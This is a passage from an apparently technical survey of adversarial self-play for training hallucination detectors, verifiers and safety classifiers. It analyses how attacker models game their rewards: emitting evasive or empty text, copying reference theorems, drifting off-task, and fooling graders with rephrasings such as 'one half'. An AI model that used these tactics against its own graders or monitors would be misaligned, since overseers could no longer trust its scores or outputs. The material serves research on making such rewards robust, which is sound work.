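The subtracted term is the chance that none of the ten runs flags the answer, in which case the reward is 0 instead of 1. The average reward peaks at about 0.70, when $q$ is about 0.23. A hallucination that the detector catches 60% of the time averages 0.40. For a faithful answer, $q$ is the detector's false-alarm rate. The average reward is only 0.09 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but 0.35 at 5% and 0.55 at 10%. Above a rate of about 6%, a faithful answer averages more than the hallucination caught 60% of the time.

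A flatter reward would reduce the incentive to game it. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the model that proposes problems earns 1 if some but not all attempts at a problem succeed, and 0 otherwise. With ten detector runs, this rule would give the hallucination an average of 0.99 and the faithful answer with a 10% false-alarm rate an average of 0.65. But the rule barely favours hard errors over easy ones. An error that the detector catches 20% of the time earns the same as one it catches 80% of the time.

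Yang and colleagues' method also lacks a safeguard that the original has. In *Absolute Zero*, a Python interpreter computes the correct answer to each task, so a low success rate indicates a difficult task. When a detector rarely flags an answer, the answer contains either a well-hidden error or no error at all.

### Two gates and a penalty

When the detector-guided reward was the only reward, the generator began to give faithful answers, which the detector seldom flagged. Yang and colleagues responded by adding two gates that each check for evidence that the answer is a hallucination.

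A question from one of the paper's prompts shows how the gates work. It asks for the year of death of the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. The chemist is William Crookes, and the correct answer is 1919.

The *absent-answer gate* passes an answer if the reference answer is missing from it. A program searches the answer for the reference text, and a language model then checks whether the answer mentions the same thing under another name, to catch cases like "the City of Light" for Paris.

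The *new-entity gate* passes an answer if it contains an entity found in neither the question nor the passages. A trained recogniser from spaCy, a language-processing library, identifies the entities. The recogniser's categories include dates, quantities and sums of money as well as names of people and places, so a made-up year can count as a new entity.

Passing either gate is enough, because requiring both would reject many real hallucinations. If the generator replaces 1919 with another year that appears in the passages, the right answer is missing, but the answer contains no new entity. If it gives 1919 correctly but adds that Crookes died in Vienna, a city the passages don't mention, the right answer is present, but so is an unsupported claim. The two gates roughly match contradiction and lack of support, the two parts of the definition of a hallucination.

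The combined condition still isn't quite an invariant, because a valid hallucination can fail it. "Crookes, a pupil of Lamy, died in 1919" contains the right answer and names only people who already appear in the question or the passages. The teacher-pupil relationship is invented, but it passes neither gate, so the generator receives no credit for a real hallucination.

With the gates in place, the generator began earning reward in another way, by producing trivial or meaningless text or refusing to answer. One example in the researchers' prompt describes Crookes as a prominent English chemist of the mid-19th century and never gives a year. Because the year 1919 is missing, the text passes the absent-answer gate, which treats a missing answer as a sign of a wrong one. The text also contains little for the detector to flag.

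Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty of −1 for trivial outputs. A list of keywords identifies refusals, and a language model identifies evasions. Its instructions ask only whether the answer supplies the information requested, so "died in 1905" is wrong but not evasive. The full reward is

$$r_G = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is trivial,}\\ I_{\text{gate}}\cdot r_{\text{det}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

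where $I_{\text{gate}}$ is 1 if the answer passes at least one gate and −1 if it fails both.

The paper is inconsistent about answers that fail both gates. It describes a penalty for them, which fits a factor of −1, but also says that only valid hallucinations receive a non-zero reward, which would require a factor of 0. Oddly, the factor of −1 also makes the size of the penalty depend on the detector's mistakes. A faithful answer loses 0.9 if one run flags it and 0.1 if nine runs do. If every run correctly leaves it unflagged, it loses nothing. In GRPO, the effect of a negative reward depends on the other answers' rewards in the group.

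### What four answers would earn

The table below shows what four possible answers to the thallium question would earn as the researchers add safeguards. The flag counts are invented for illustration. Where an answer fails both gates, the value in brackets is what it would earn if the factor were 0.

| Answer | Runs that flag it | Detector-guided reward only | With the gates | With the gates and the trivial penalty |
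|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: "Crookes died in 1919." | 1 of 10 | 0.9 | −0.9 (0) | −0.9 (0) |
| Hallucinated: "Crookes died in 1905." | 6 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Evasive: "Crookes was a prominent chemist." | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Faithful with a new name: "Crookes, from England, died in 1919." | 1 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last answer still gets the highest reward after all the fixes. If the question and passages call Crookes English but never use the word "England", the recogniser finds a place name in the answer that appears in neither. The new-entity gate then passes the answer even though the passages fully support it.

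This loophole opens only when a new name adds no new claim. If the answer instead said that Crookes died in London, and the passages didn't say where he died, it would be a hallucination by the researchers' definition even if it were true. Errors by the recogniser can cause further mistakes, though. By spaCy's reported figures, about 85% of the entities it marks are correct, and it finds about 86% of those present. If it misses a name in the passages but finds the same name in the answer, a correctly copied name can look new.

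The absent-answer gate has a similar weakness with yes-or-no questions. Of 100 examples sampled in *HotpotQA*, six had "yes" or "no" as the answer. A model asked whether two bands are both American might correctly reply "Both bands come from the United States". The word "yes" doesn't appear, so the text search counts the reference answer as missing. The language model then has to judge whether the reply mentions the same entity as "yes", but "yes" isn't an entity.

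Only two of the five tests, the search for the reference text and the keyword list for refusals, rely entirely on fixed rules. The new-entity gate applies a simple comparison to the output of a trained neural network. The tests for aliases and evasions call a language model, and the researchers use the untrained base model for this to avoid relying on any outside model. The generator starts from the same base model, so it is trained against a frozen copy of its initial version. If that copy consistently misses some disguised form of the correct answer, or some style of evasion, the generator can learn to produce it.

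### Removing the safeguards

To test the safeguards, Yang and colleagues trained generators with and without them and gave each one 500 new questions. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a smaller model than in their main experiments. They counted how many answers earned a positive reward and so would qualify for the detector's training. They also read ten random answers per version to see how many were real hallucinations.

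| Version | Real hallucinations among ten | Answers with positive reward | Average reward of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 9 | 91 of 500 | 0.288 |
| No trivial penalty | 7 | 277 of 500 | 0.333 |
| No gates | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.000 |
| Neither | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.000 |

Without the gates, the generator earned reward on every question, even though none of its ten answers was a hallucination. The trivial penalty alone didn't prevent this, because a faithful answer isn't trivial.

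The evidence for the trivial penalty is much weaker. Nine of ten sampled answers were real hallucinations with the penalty and seven of ten without it, a difference of two answers. The 95% confidence intervals are about 55% to nearly 100% and about 35% to 93%. The penalty also greatly reduced the amount of training data. If the sampled rates hold for the answers with positive reward, the full version yields about 82 real hallucinations and 9 false labels, while the version without the penalty yields about 194 and 83. A designer who could remove bad labels some other way might prefer the larger batch.

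The average reward of 1.000 is higher than the published formula allows. With ten detector runs, an answer can receive at most 0.9, when exactly one run flags it. The average could be 1 if answers that no run flagged received $1-0=1$, which would mean that this experiment left out the rule giving undetected answers zero. The generator would then have been trained on a reward that was easier to game than the published one, and faithful answers would have been rewarded even against a perfect detector. The collapse did happen, but it may not show how quickly the published reward would fail without gates.

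The average of 0.288 in the full version means that the detector caught these hallucinations in about seven of ten runs. That is well above the 23% at which the reward peaks, so most of what the generator produced was still fairly easy to catch. The experiment removes both gates together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. It also measures only the generator's output, not the accuracy of a detector trained on that output.

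### The detector's results

The detector's main test is the *RAGTruth* test set. *LUMINA* (2025), which uses the same collection, reports 2,700 test examples and 15,090 training examples. They cover question answering, summaries of news articles, and short articles written from structured data. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The table gives averages over the three tasks, in percent.

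| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no reasoning, fine-tuned on human labels | 80.6 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| The same after one round of self-play | 81.0 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Llama, no reasoning, fine-tuned on human labels | 81.2 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| The same after one round of self-play | 80.2 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| Qwen with reasoning, reinforcement learning on human labels | 79.6 | 63.1 | 70.1 |
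| Qwen with reasoning, one round of self-play | 77.1 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Qwen with reasoning, three rounds of self-play | 77.2 | 72.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning | 68.3 | 83.1 | 74.5 |

For detectors without reasoning, one round of self-play adds between one and two points of F1. On articles written from structured data, however, the Qwen detector stays at 91.5 and the Llama detector gains only 0.1, although Yang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent on all three tasks. With reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, after three rounds. That is a good result for its size, but the same model scores higher, at 78.9, without reasoning or self-play.

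Most of the reasoning detector's gain comes from a task it never practised during self-play. Self-play used only question answering, where F1 rose only from 69.7 to 71.1 compared with reinforcement learning on human labels. On articles written from structured data, it rose from 72.2 to 81.4. The researchers take this as a sign that better reasoning transfers between tasks. But on those articles recall rose by 16 points while precision fell by 2, so the detector was flagging more answers, which may explain part of the gain. Training on a batch in which half the answers are labelled "hallucinated" could have that effect without making the detector much better at telling good answers from bad. This explanation fits the later rounds less well, because average recall rose by 2.5 points between the first and third rounds and precision didn't fall.

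The system relies on some external supervision, although the researchers describe it as improving without any. People marked the hallucinations that the detector first learns from, and the absent-answer gate depends on the stored answers in *HotpotQA*. Moya and colleagues' proof implies that the detector's verdicts alone would not have been enough.

### Gaming the difficulty

Even when every label is right, a model can game a reward for hard but solvable tasks. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose mathematical theorems and another to prove them in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by a program. The proposer got no reward for a theorem if every proof attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise, its reward was 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded. The prover couldn't claim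 a false success, but over a long run the proposer learned to write needlessly complicated theorems that did little to help the prover with the problems the researchers wanted solved. More than 80% of these theorems ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or".

Bailey and colleagues got better results by multiplying the reward by a score from a third model, the Guide, which rates a theorem's relevance and clarity. They estimate that the full method would eventually solve 7% more of the target problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. The Guide is itself a language model judge, and they wrote its instructions after a long test run in which they repeatedly checked the generated theorems for flaws. Their main run lasted 200 rounds, while Hallucination Self-Play stopped after three. A hallucination generator might degrade in a similar way over a longer run, for instance by burying a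 trivial error in a long, tangled answer. The gates wouldn't prevent that, since they test only for signs of an error.

*CompassPlay* (2026) addresses a related weakness, that two equally hard tasks can differ in how much they teach. It rewards a task if training on it would push the solver's weights in roughly the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In programming self-play, this improved accuracy over the difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics. In theorem proving, however, the proposer could see the theorem whose proof served as the reference, and it learned to copy that theorem. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, compared with less than 1% under the plain difficulty reward. A fixed rule suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by 1 minus the share of words that the two theorems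 have in common.

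## Checking that a planted error is really an error

Hallucination Self-Play rewards an answer if the reference answer is missing from it or if it names something new, but these are only signs of an error. In mathematics, a program can often check for an error more directly, by comparing two values instead of searching a text. Most of the systems below train their attackers on mathematics problems. These systems differ in what they compare and in how much they penalize the attacker for a true statement.

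### Prover-verifier games

In complexity theory, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier check the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Anil and colleagues turned this into a game between neural networks in 2021 and tried it in toy experiments. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to large language models at OpenAI. They wanted solutions that people could check easily, and used a small verifier model as a stand-in for a person. A single prover model is instructed to act either as a helpful prover, which has to convince the verifier with correct solutions, or as a sneaky prover, which has to convince it with wrong ones. The sneaky prover is the attacker, and the verifier is both defender and judge.

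The problems are grade-school word problems with stored answers. A program built on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, compares each solution's final answer with the stored one. The result counts toward the prover's reward and provides the verifier's training label. If the sneaky prover accidentally solves a problem correctly, the program still labels the solution correct, and the verifier trains on that label. In Hallucination Self-Play, the same accident would add a false label whenever it got past the gates.

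One of the later errors shows what the sneaky prover learned. Two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost of the paint. Each gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky prover divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then reasons correctly from the wrong number, so it buys four gallons instead of three and concludes that each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

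### Two rewards for the sneaky prover

Let $V$ be the verifier's score for a solution, and $V'$ the same score minus the average for the batch of solutions to that problem. The main reward for the sneaky prover is

$$R_{\text{main}} = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is wrong,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is correct,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

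An unconvincing solution costs 1 whether it is right or wrong, so this reward puts persuasion before wrongness. The alternative, which Kirchner and colleagues call the correctness-gated reward, reverses the order:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the solution is wrong,}\\ -2 & \text{if the solution is correct.} \end{cases}$$

The constant −2 is lower than almost any score the verifier gives, so even a wrong solution that the verifier scores very low gets a higher reward than a correct one. The table compares the two rewards on four solutions with invented scores. The scores average zero, so $V$ and $V'$ are equal.

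| Sneaky prover's solution | Verifier's score | Main reward | Correctness-gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a subtle flaw | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Wrong, with an obvious slip | −0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Wrong and incoherent | −1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |

Neither reward favors the correct solution, but the main reward ranks it second. This violates an assumption of the theory behind the game, which requires a solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than any solution that doesn't. The gated reward satisfies the assumption.

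The main reward still worked better. With it, the sneaky prover needed more training steps each round to find convincing wrong solutions, a sign that the verifier was getting harder to fool. With the gated reward, the sneaky prover quickly stopped giving correct answers, but its wrong answers took longer to become convincing. The number of steps it needed fell between the first and third rounds and didn't begin to rise until the fifth.

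Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gated reward drives the two roles into different writing styles early on, which would let the verifier tell right from wrong by style without checking any arithmetic. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to guess which role wrote a solution. The classifier could easily tell the roles apart throughout under the gated reward. Under the main reward, it was nearly perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance in the last. These results support their explanation but don't settle it, because they tuned the mix of training data for the main reward and reused it for the gated one. They acknowledge that better settings might have helped.

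They also tried dropping the truth check from the reward. They trained a prover with no assigned role on the verifier's score alone until fewer than a fifth of its solutions were correct, then trained the next verifier on a balanced sample of that prover's correct and incorrect solutions. With this method, too, most verifiers became harder to exploit over several rounds. The labels still came from the stored answers, which suggests that a truth check can be useful for labeling even when it plays no part in the attacker's reward.

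The check needs a stored answer for every problem, which Kirchner and colleagues call a prerequisite of their method, but comparing answers takes almost no compute. The check is unreliable when the stored answers are wrong. The researchers added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT and acknowledge that some may have wrong labels. On a mislabeled problem, a sneaky prover that gives the right answer receives the verifier's full score. The check also doesn't test the reasoning, so it counts a muddled argument as correct if it happens to reach the right number, and changing only the last line of a flawless argument is enough to make it a planted error.

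### Comparing a step with the original

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, plant errors in single steps. A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A generator takes a correct step from a stored solution to a competition problem and rewrites it to make it wrong, and the reward model decides whether the rewritten step is correct. The generator earns

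$$r_G = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the step is wrong and the reward model accepts it,}\\ 0 & \text{if the step is wrong and the reward model catches it,}\\ -1 & \text{if the step is still correct.} \end{cases}$$

The reward model receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Even against a perfect reward model, the generator gets a higher reward for introducing an error than for leaving the step correct.

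A program called an oracle decides whether the step is still correct, without using a language model. It first applies four filters to keep the rewrite close to the original. The new step must be between half and twice as long as the original, must not be identical to it, and may change at most 35% of the text. The two steps must also fall within a set range of similarity, measured with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers.

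Other tests check for the error itself. The program converts both steps into algebra, where possible, and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. It also evaluates both at sample values and compares the results to within one part in a million. Further tests check for illegal operations, theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, and inconsistent units. The last group compares the names, numbers, operators and variable roles in the two steps.

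One of the paper's examples shows why comparing the algebra isn't enough. A solver has to evaluate $(x^5-1)/(x-1)$ at $x=1$, cancels the common factor $x-1$, and gets 5. The expressions before and after the cancellation simplify to the same thing, but at $x=1$ the cancellation divides by zero. The test for illegal operations is meant to catch such errors.

All this requires a step-by-step reference solution, not just a final answer. The amount of computing seems modest. Training took 72 GPU hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS, a rival method that gets its step labels by searching through possible solutions.

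The closeness filters reject real errors that are worded differently from the correct step. Juneja and colleagues illustrate their generator's improvement with a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll. Late in training, the generator averages two probabilities without weighting them and gets 1/4 instead of 2/9. They present this as a deceptive error. But the step is nearly twice as long as the correct step printed with it, so turning one into the other would mean changing more than 40% of the text. The published filter should have rejected it, unless the generator was rewriting some other step.

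The opposite mistake is possible because a step can differ from the reference and still be true. If the reference step is $x^2 = 9$, a rewrite to $x = \pm 3$ is correct but not the same expression, so an equivalence test would wrongly flag it as an error.

Training also gives an attacker little incentive to learn errors that its checker can't recognise. The trained reward model still missed errors in which a solver applied a theorem whose conditions weren't met, such as using the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator was too small to invent such errors. The oracle may also have contributed. Its list of tests includes theorem conditions, but the description doesn't explain how a program would check them.

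They report that their reward model improved the accuracy of the models it guided by 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS. However, the averages in their results table don't match the individual scores, and a plain mean of those scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. They also tested the method without two of its stabilising features, but they kept the oracle in those tests, so the oracle's contribution is unknown.

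### Testing a step by what follows

Most solutions that a language model writes have no reference steps to compare with, so *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a planted error by its effect on the final answer. A "sneaky generator" alters one step of a correct solution. The model that wrote the solution then finishes it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do. Only altered steps that pass this test go to the critic, the defender in this game.

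This test needs only the final answer to each problem, but it takes far more computing than the other checks. Before self-play, 21.5% of the generator's attempts passed the test against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen solver. Chen and colleagues don't report how many completions they ran per step. At that pass rate, with four completions from each version, one accepted error would take about 37 completions.

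A harmless rewrite can also pass the check by chance. Suppose a rewrite makes no substantive change and the solver succeeds half the time on either version. With four completions each, the solver reaches the 75% mark on the original with probability 5/16 and fails every attempt on the rewrite with probability 1/16, so the rewrite passes about 2% of the time. With eight completions each, it passes about 0.06% of the time.

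More completions would not remove the systematic mistakes. If the solver repairs a real error in even one completion, the test rejects the step, which excludes many errors that a careful solver can recover from. If a true but misleading remark makes every completion go wrong, the test accepts the remark as an error, and the critic trains on a true statement labelled false.

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows that an attacker needs to be penalized for failed attempts. They normally train the generator on three equal groups of examples: steps that failed the completion test, steps that passed but didn't fool the critic, and steps that passed and fooled it. When they left out the failed steps, only 12.1% of attempts passed the test, compared with 21.5% before any self-play. Discarding invalid attempts keeps them out of the critic's training data, but it doesn't teach the generator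 to stop producing them.

With the full method, the generator's pass rate rose to 33.6%. The critic's average score on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people marked the errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

### Incorrectness as the main reward

Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, use a softer version of the gate. The attacker writes a complete wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and the defender, which also sees the reference answer, writes a diagnosis of what went wrong. A third model, which doesn't train, then tries to correct the answer with the help of the diagnosis. All the rewards use the same formula, which combines a main goal $a$ with a secondary goal $b$:

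$$\mathcal R(a,b) = \max(a,\,0.05)\cdot(0.6+0.4\,b).$$

The attacker's reward applies the formula twice. In the first application, the main goal is an answer that differs from the reference, and format and length are secondary. The second application takes the resulting score as its main goal and the failures of the defender and the corrector as its secondary goal. If the format and length are right, a wrong answer earns 0.99 when it makes both the defender and the corrector fail, and 0.61 when the defender diagnoses it and the corrector repairs it. A correct answer earns at most 0.05.

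Zou and colleagues included the floor of 0.05 so that the attacker would keep exploring when it fails at its main goal. Even this small reward can have a large effect, because they train with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards and so removes their scale. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. Seven earn 0.03, and one earns 0.05 because the defender reports an error that isn't there and the corrector then spoils the answer. That answer's advantage is about 2.6, the same as if it had earned 1 and the others 0. The update makes the attacker more likely to write correct answers that the defender mistakes for wrong ones. A gate that set all eight rewards to zero would have left the attacker unchanged. Once a group contains a wrong answer, though, its much larger reward dominates, so the problem should fade as the attacker learns to write wrong answers.

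A wrong answer does not necessarily contain a convincing mistake. Zou and colleagues compared three attackers on 94 test problems. The first trained without an adversary, and in 31.9% of its answers the reasoning was correct and only the final result had changed. The second had to score well with an off-the-shelf reward model, and 94.6% of its answers contained obvious mistakes or revealed that they were wrong. The third trained with the full method, and 92.6% of its answers had neither fault. Five models that tried to diagnose and correct the answers failed on average on 27% of the first attacker's answers, 39% of the second's and 56% of the third's.

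The second attacker is a weak substitute for the prover-verifier game, because Kirchner and colleagues train a new verifier on fresh attacks in every round. The changed final results are more revealing, because they meet the condition that the answer differs from the reference, yet a defender learns almost nothing about reasoning from them.

### How harshly to punish the truth

All the designs give the attacker less reward for a true statement than for a successful error. They differ in how the reward for a true statement compares with the reward for an error that the defender catches, and this affects what sort of error the attacker learns to make.

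A subtle error is close to the truth, so an attacker trying to write one will sometimes write something true instead. Suppose this happens in 30% of subtle attempts, and the other 70% fool the defender half the time. A crude attempt always produces a real error, and the defender always catches it. The table gives the average reward for each strategy under three of the designs.

| Design | True statement | Caught error | Undetected error | Subtle attempts, average | Crude errors, average |
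|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.30 | −1 |
| Zou and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Under Juneja and colleagues' rewards, subtle errors earn only slightly more than crude ones, and crude errors would become the better choice if slightly more attempts at subtle errors turned out to be true statements. Under Zou and colleagues' reward, crude errors already earn more. Chen and colleagues penalize true statements and caught errors equally, so an attacker that tries for a subtle error and writes a true statement loses no more than if its error had been caught. The drawback is that an attacker that rarely fools the critic has little reason to prefer a real error to a true statement.

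The correctness-gated reward has the same bias towards crude errors, since it penalizes a correct solution by 2 and an unconvincing wrong one by less. This could be another reason the sneaky prover became wrong quickly but convincing slowly, though Kirchner and colleagues don't propose it. The bias disappears if the attacker never writes a true statement by accident. Subtle attempts would then average 0.5 under Juneja and colleagues' payoffs and 0.80 under Zou and colleagues' reward.

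### One half, written three ways

Every check so far involves deciding whether two answers are the same. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2, and an attacker that has to give a wrong answer writes "0.5", "one half" or "not 1/2". The first two are correct, so they should earn nothing. The third is false, although it hardly counts as an answer. The table shows which of these answers different checks would accept as planted errors.

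| Check | "0.5" | "one half" | "not 1/2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | reject | reject | accept |
| Exact comparison of the text | accept | accept | accept |
| Search for "1/2" in the text | accept | accept | reject |
| Algebra, with unreadable answers counted as wrong | reject | accept | accept |
| Algebra, with unreadable answers voided | reject | reject | reject |
| Completion test | reject | reject | accept, if it always misleads the solver |

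The text search gets all three wrong because, like a search for "Paris", it can't detect other wordings or a negation.

An algebra program can check that 0.5 equals 1/2, but it can't parse "one half". Marking answers wrong because the program can't parse them would reward the attacker for a correct answer, as with the full stop after "Paris". If Kirchner and colleagues' grader worked this way, a sneaky prover that correctly answered "one half" would receive the verifier's score instead of a penalty, and the verifier would train on a correct solution labelled wrong. They make this less likely by asking for a final line that contains only a number.

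Juneja and colleagues' algebraic tests can also give no verdict, which happens when the program can't convert a step. An undecided case should earn the attacker nothing. The system then loses an occasional real error, such as "not 1/2", but this loss is small. Letting the remaining tests decide would be riskier, because replacing "1/2" with "one half" changes the numbers in the step and can look like a planted error.

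The completion test does best because it doesn't compare the steps. A solver can continue from "one half" as easily as from "1/2". But the way a number is written still matters at the end, when a program compares the completed answers with the stored one. If a harmless rewrite leads the solver to finish in decimals, and the program doesn't recognise 0.5 as 1/2, every completion from the altered step counts as a failure and the test accepts a correct step as an error.

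Zou and colleagues don't specify how they compare answers, so their reward could go either way on the first two spellings.

A language model can understand an answer written as "one half", but using one reintroduces the errors of a model judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the language model's role in scoring answers to questions about images. For criteria that a fixed program can check, the model only extracts the value from a response, and the program compares it with the target. The model doesn't see the target while extracting, because it might copy the target instead of reading the response. It also isn't allowed to turn a complicated claim into a yes-or-no judgment and pass that to the program. Criteria that require understanding language, such as whether a response means the same as a reference text, still go to a language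 model judge, which sees the reference and awards the credit itself.

The test used 1,000 deliberately faulty responses, a quarter of which were attacks designed to fool the grader. The full design gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of the attacks, compared with 21.2% without the fixed program and 22.4% when the model could see the target. On responses that never settled on a final answer, the rates were 11.5%, 15.1% and 15.7%, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed at about 95% throughout. The improvements are modest, and an attacker could still do a lot with an 18% error rate.

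The responses without a final answer pose much the same problem as "not 1/2". The correct value may appear several times in the working, but the response never gives it as the answer. In an adversarial game, if an extractor picked out that value anyway, the attacker would lose its reward for a real error.

Tests of a grader also need to check that each response written as an attack is actually wrong. If one happens to state the target, the grader should credit it, and counting that credit as a false positive would understate the grader's accuracy. Deleting every response that contains the target would remove these cases, but also responses that mention the target only to deny it.

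## Rejecting empty, evasive and off-task outputs

If a check requires only that an attacker's answer differ from "Paris", an empty string passes, and so does a refusal, a vague remark or a row of stray symbols. Safety training has a related problem, because the attacker has to disguise a particular harmful request, but it may be easier to get a harmful answer to a different request or to send a prompt that contains no request.

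### Why training finds empty outputs

A real attack has to suit its task, so one that works on one question may fail on the next. An output without substance can be the same every time, so if the judge accepts one stock phrase, that phrase earns reward on every task and all the updates push the attacker in the same direction.

In safety training, attackers often produce evasive outputs from the start, because most begin as models trained to refuse harmful requests. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) found in *MAGIC* that an ordinary Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful queries, so they first fine-tuned it on examples of rewriting. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that reasoning models often recognised the task as adversarial and censored themselves. Before training, their reasoning attacker succeeded on none of the requests in one test set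 and 0.5% of those in another. By Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, refusals that the judge accepts are therefore strong candidates to dominate the attacker's outputs.

Developers mostly build and test judges on genuine attempts. A safety classifier that must label every answer harmful or harmless has no category for an empty one. Language-model judges have accepted answers with no content, such as a single punctuation mark. Retraining them on such answers, labelled as wrong, has nearly eliminated the error for the kinds of empty answer tested.

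### The usual rules

A few lines of code can reject most trivial outputs without retraining the judge. Each rule also rejects some valid ones.

| Rule | Gaming it stops | Valid output it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| The output isn't empty | Silence that the judge mistakes for success | A hallucination detector's empty list, which means "no errors found" |
| The software can parse it | Output that breaks the scoring and gets a default score | A good attack with a missing tag |
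| Its length is within limits | One-word outputs, or padding that buries an error | "1905" as a wrong date |
| It isn't a copy of the input | An unchanged step presented as a planted error | A step with one changed sign, if the rule also bars near-copies |
| It isn't a refusal | Declining the task | "Thallium cannot be detected by spectroscopy", a false claim containing the keyword "cannot" |
| It uses the expected script | Switching languages to confuse the judge | A correct translation into Russian |
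| It has no code blocks, headings or numbered lists | An attacker that answers the harmful request itself instead of prompting the defender | An attack prompt that needs a list |

Whether a rule against unchanged copies makes sense depends on the game. When the task is to plant an error in a true statement, an unchanged copy is still true and should earn no reward. In a safety game, an unchanged harmful request is a valid attack, and if the defender complies, the attacker has found a real weakness.

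Voiding an occasional valid attack does little harm because the attacker can write another, but if a rule voids a whole class of valid attacks, the attacker stops producing that class and the defender never trains on it. A reward of zero may also not be enough to stop an attacker from refusing. If its real attempts fail and earn zero too, refusing scores no worse than trying, which is an argument for a negative reward like the one Yang and colleagues give trivial answers.

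The rules about script and formatting come from Bullwinkel and colleagues. Their defender loses its whole reward if the request is in English but more than 30% of the letters in its answer are non-Latin, so an answer in French would pass. The formatting rule is weaker than a gate because it cancels only the attacker's score for prompt quality. The attacker keeps its score from the defender's answer, which has twice the weight.

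A parsing rule can also change how a model behaves. Liu and colleagues require both the attacker and the defender to separate private reasoning from a public answer, and they add or subtract a fixed amount of reward depending on whether the software can split the two. Wen and colleagues require this separation only of the attacker. When they also required it of the defender, the defender answered 70.0% of the prompts in XSTest, a test set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 94.5% under their normal method.

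Liu and colleagues report the opposite for a Llama model. Without the reasoning format, the model answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks in another collection, WildJailbreak, compared with 93.6% under their full method. The effect of the format remains unclear because the two teams used different models and Liu's full method also includes fine-tuning on ordinary conversations.

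### When the attacker changes the subject

Models refuse some harmful requests less reliably than others. If the judge checks only whether the defender's answer is harmful, an attacker can raise its reward by replacing the request it received with one the defender is less likely to refuse.

In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on a safety judge's score alone. The reward kept rising while the prompts gradually lost the intent of the original requests. One prompt eventually contained only rules for formatting the response. The researchers conclude that the attacker had overfitted to the judge, which gave high scores even when the prompts didn't reliably produce harmful answers.

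Liu and colleagues saw a similar drift when they trained an attacker against a defender that didn't learn. The attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns, whatever seed prompt it received. The share of rewrites that stayed in the seed's class, harmful or harmless, dropped to about 60%. Half the seeds in their training data are harmful, so an attacker that ignored its seed and always wrote something harmful would score 50%.

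Their reward includes a faithfulness term meant to prevent this, which is a bonus for staying in the seed's class and becomes a penalty when the class changes. The table shows what an attacker would earn on a harmful seed under three published rewards, with every fixed amount set to 1 and the bonus for correct format left out.

| What happens | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
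|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite, harmful answer | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Faithful rewrite, refusal | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Different harmful request, harmful answer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless request, helpful answer | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues' term penalises a switch to a harmless topic but not to another harmful one, because the class stays the same. An attacker that turned every harmful seed into a request about disinformation would not be penalised.

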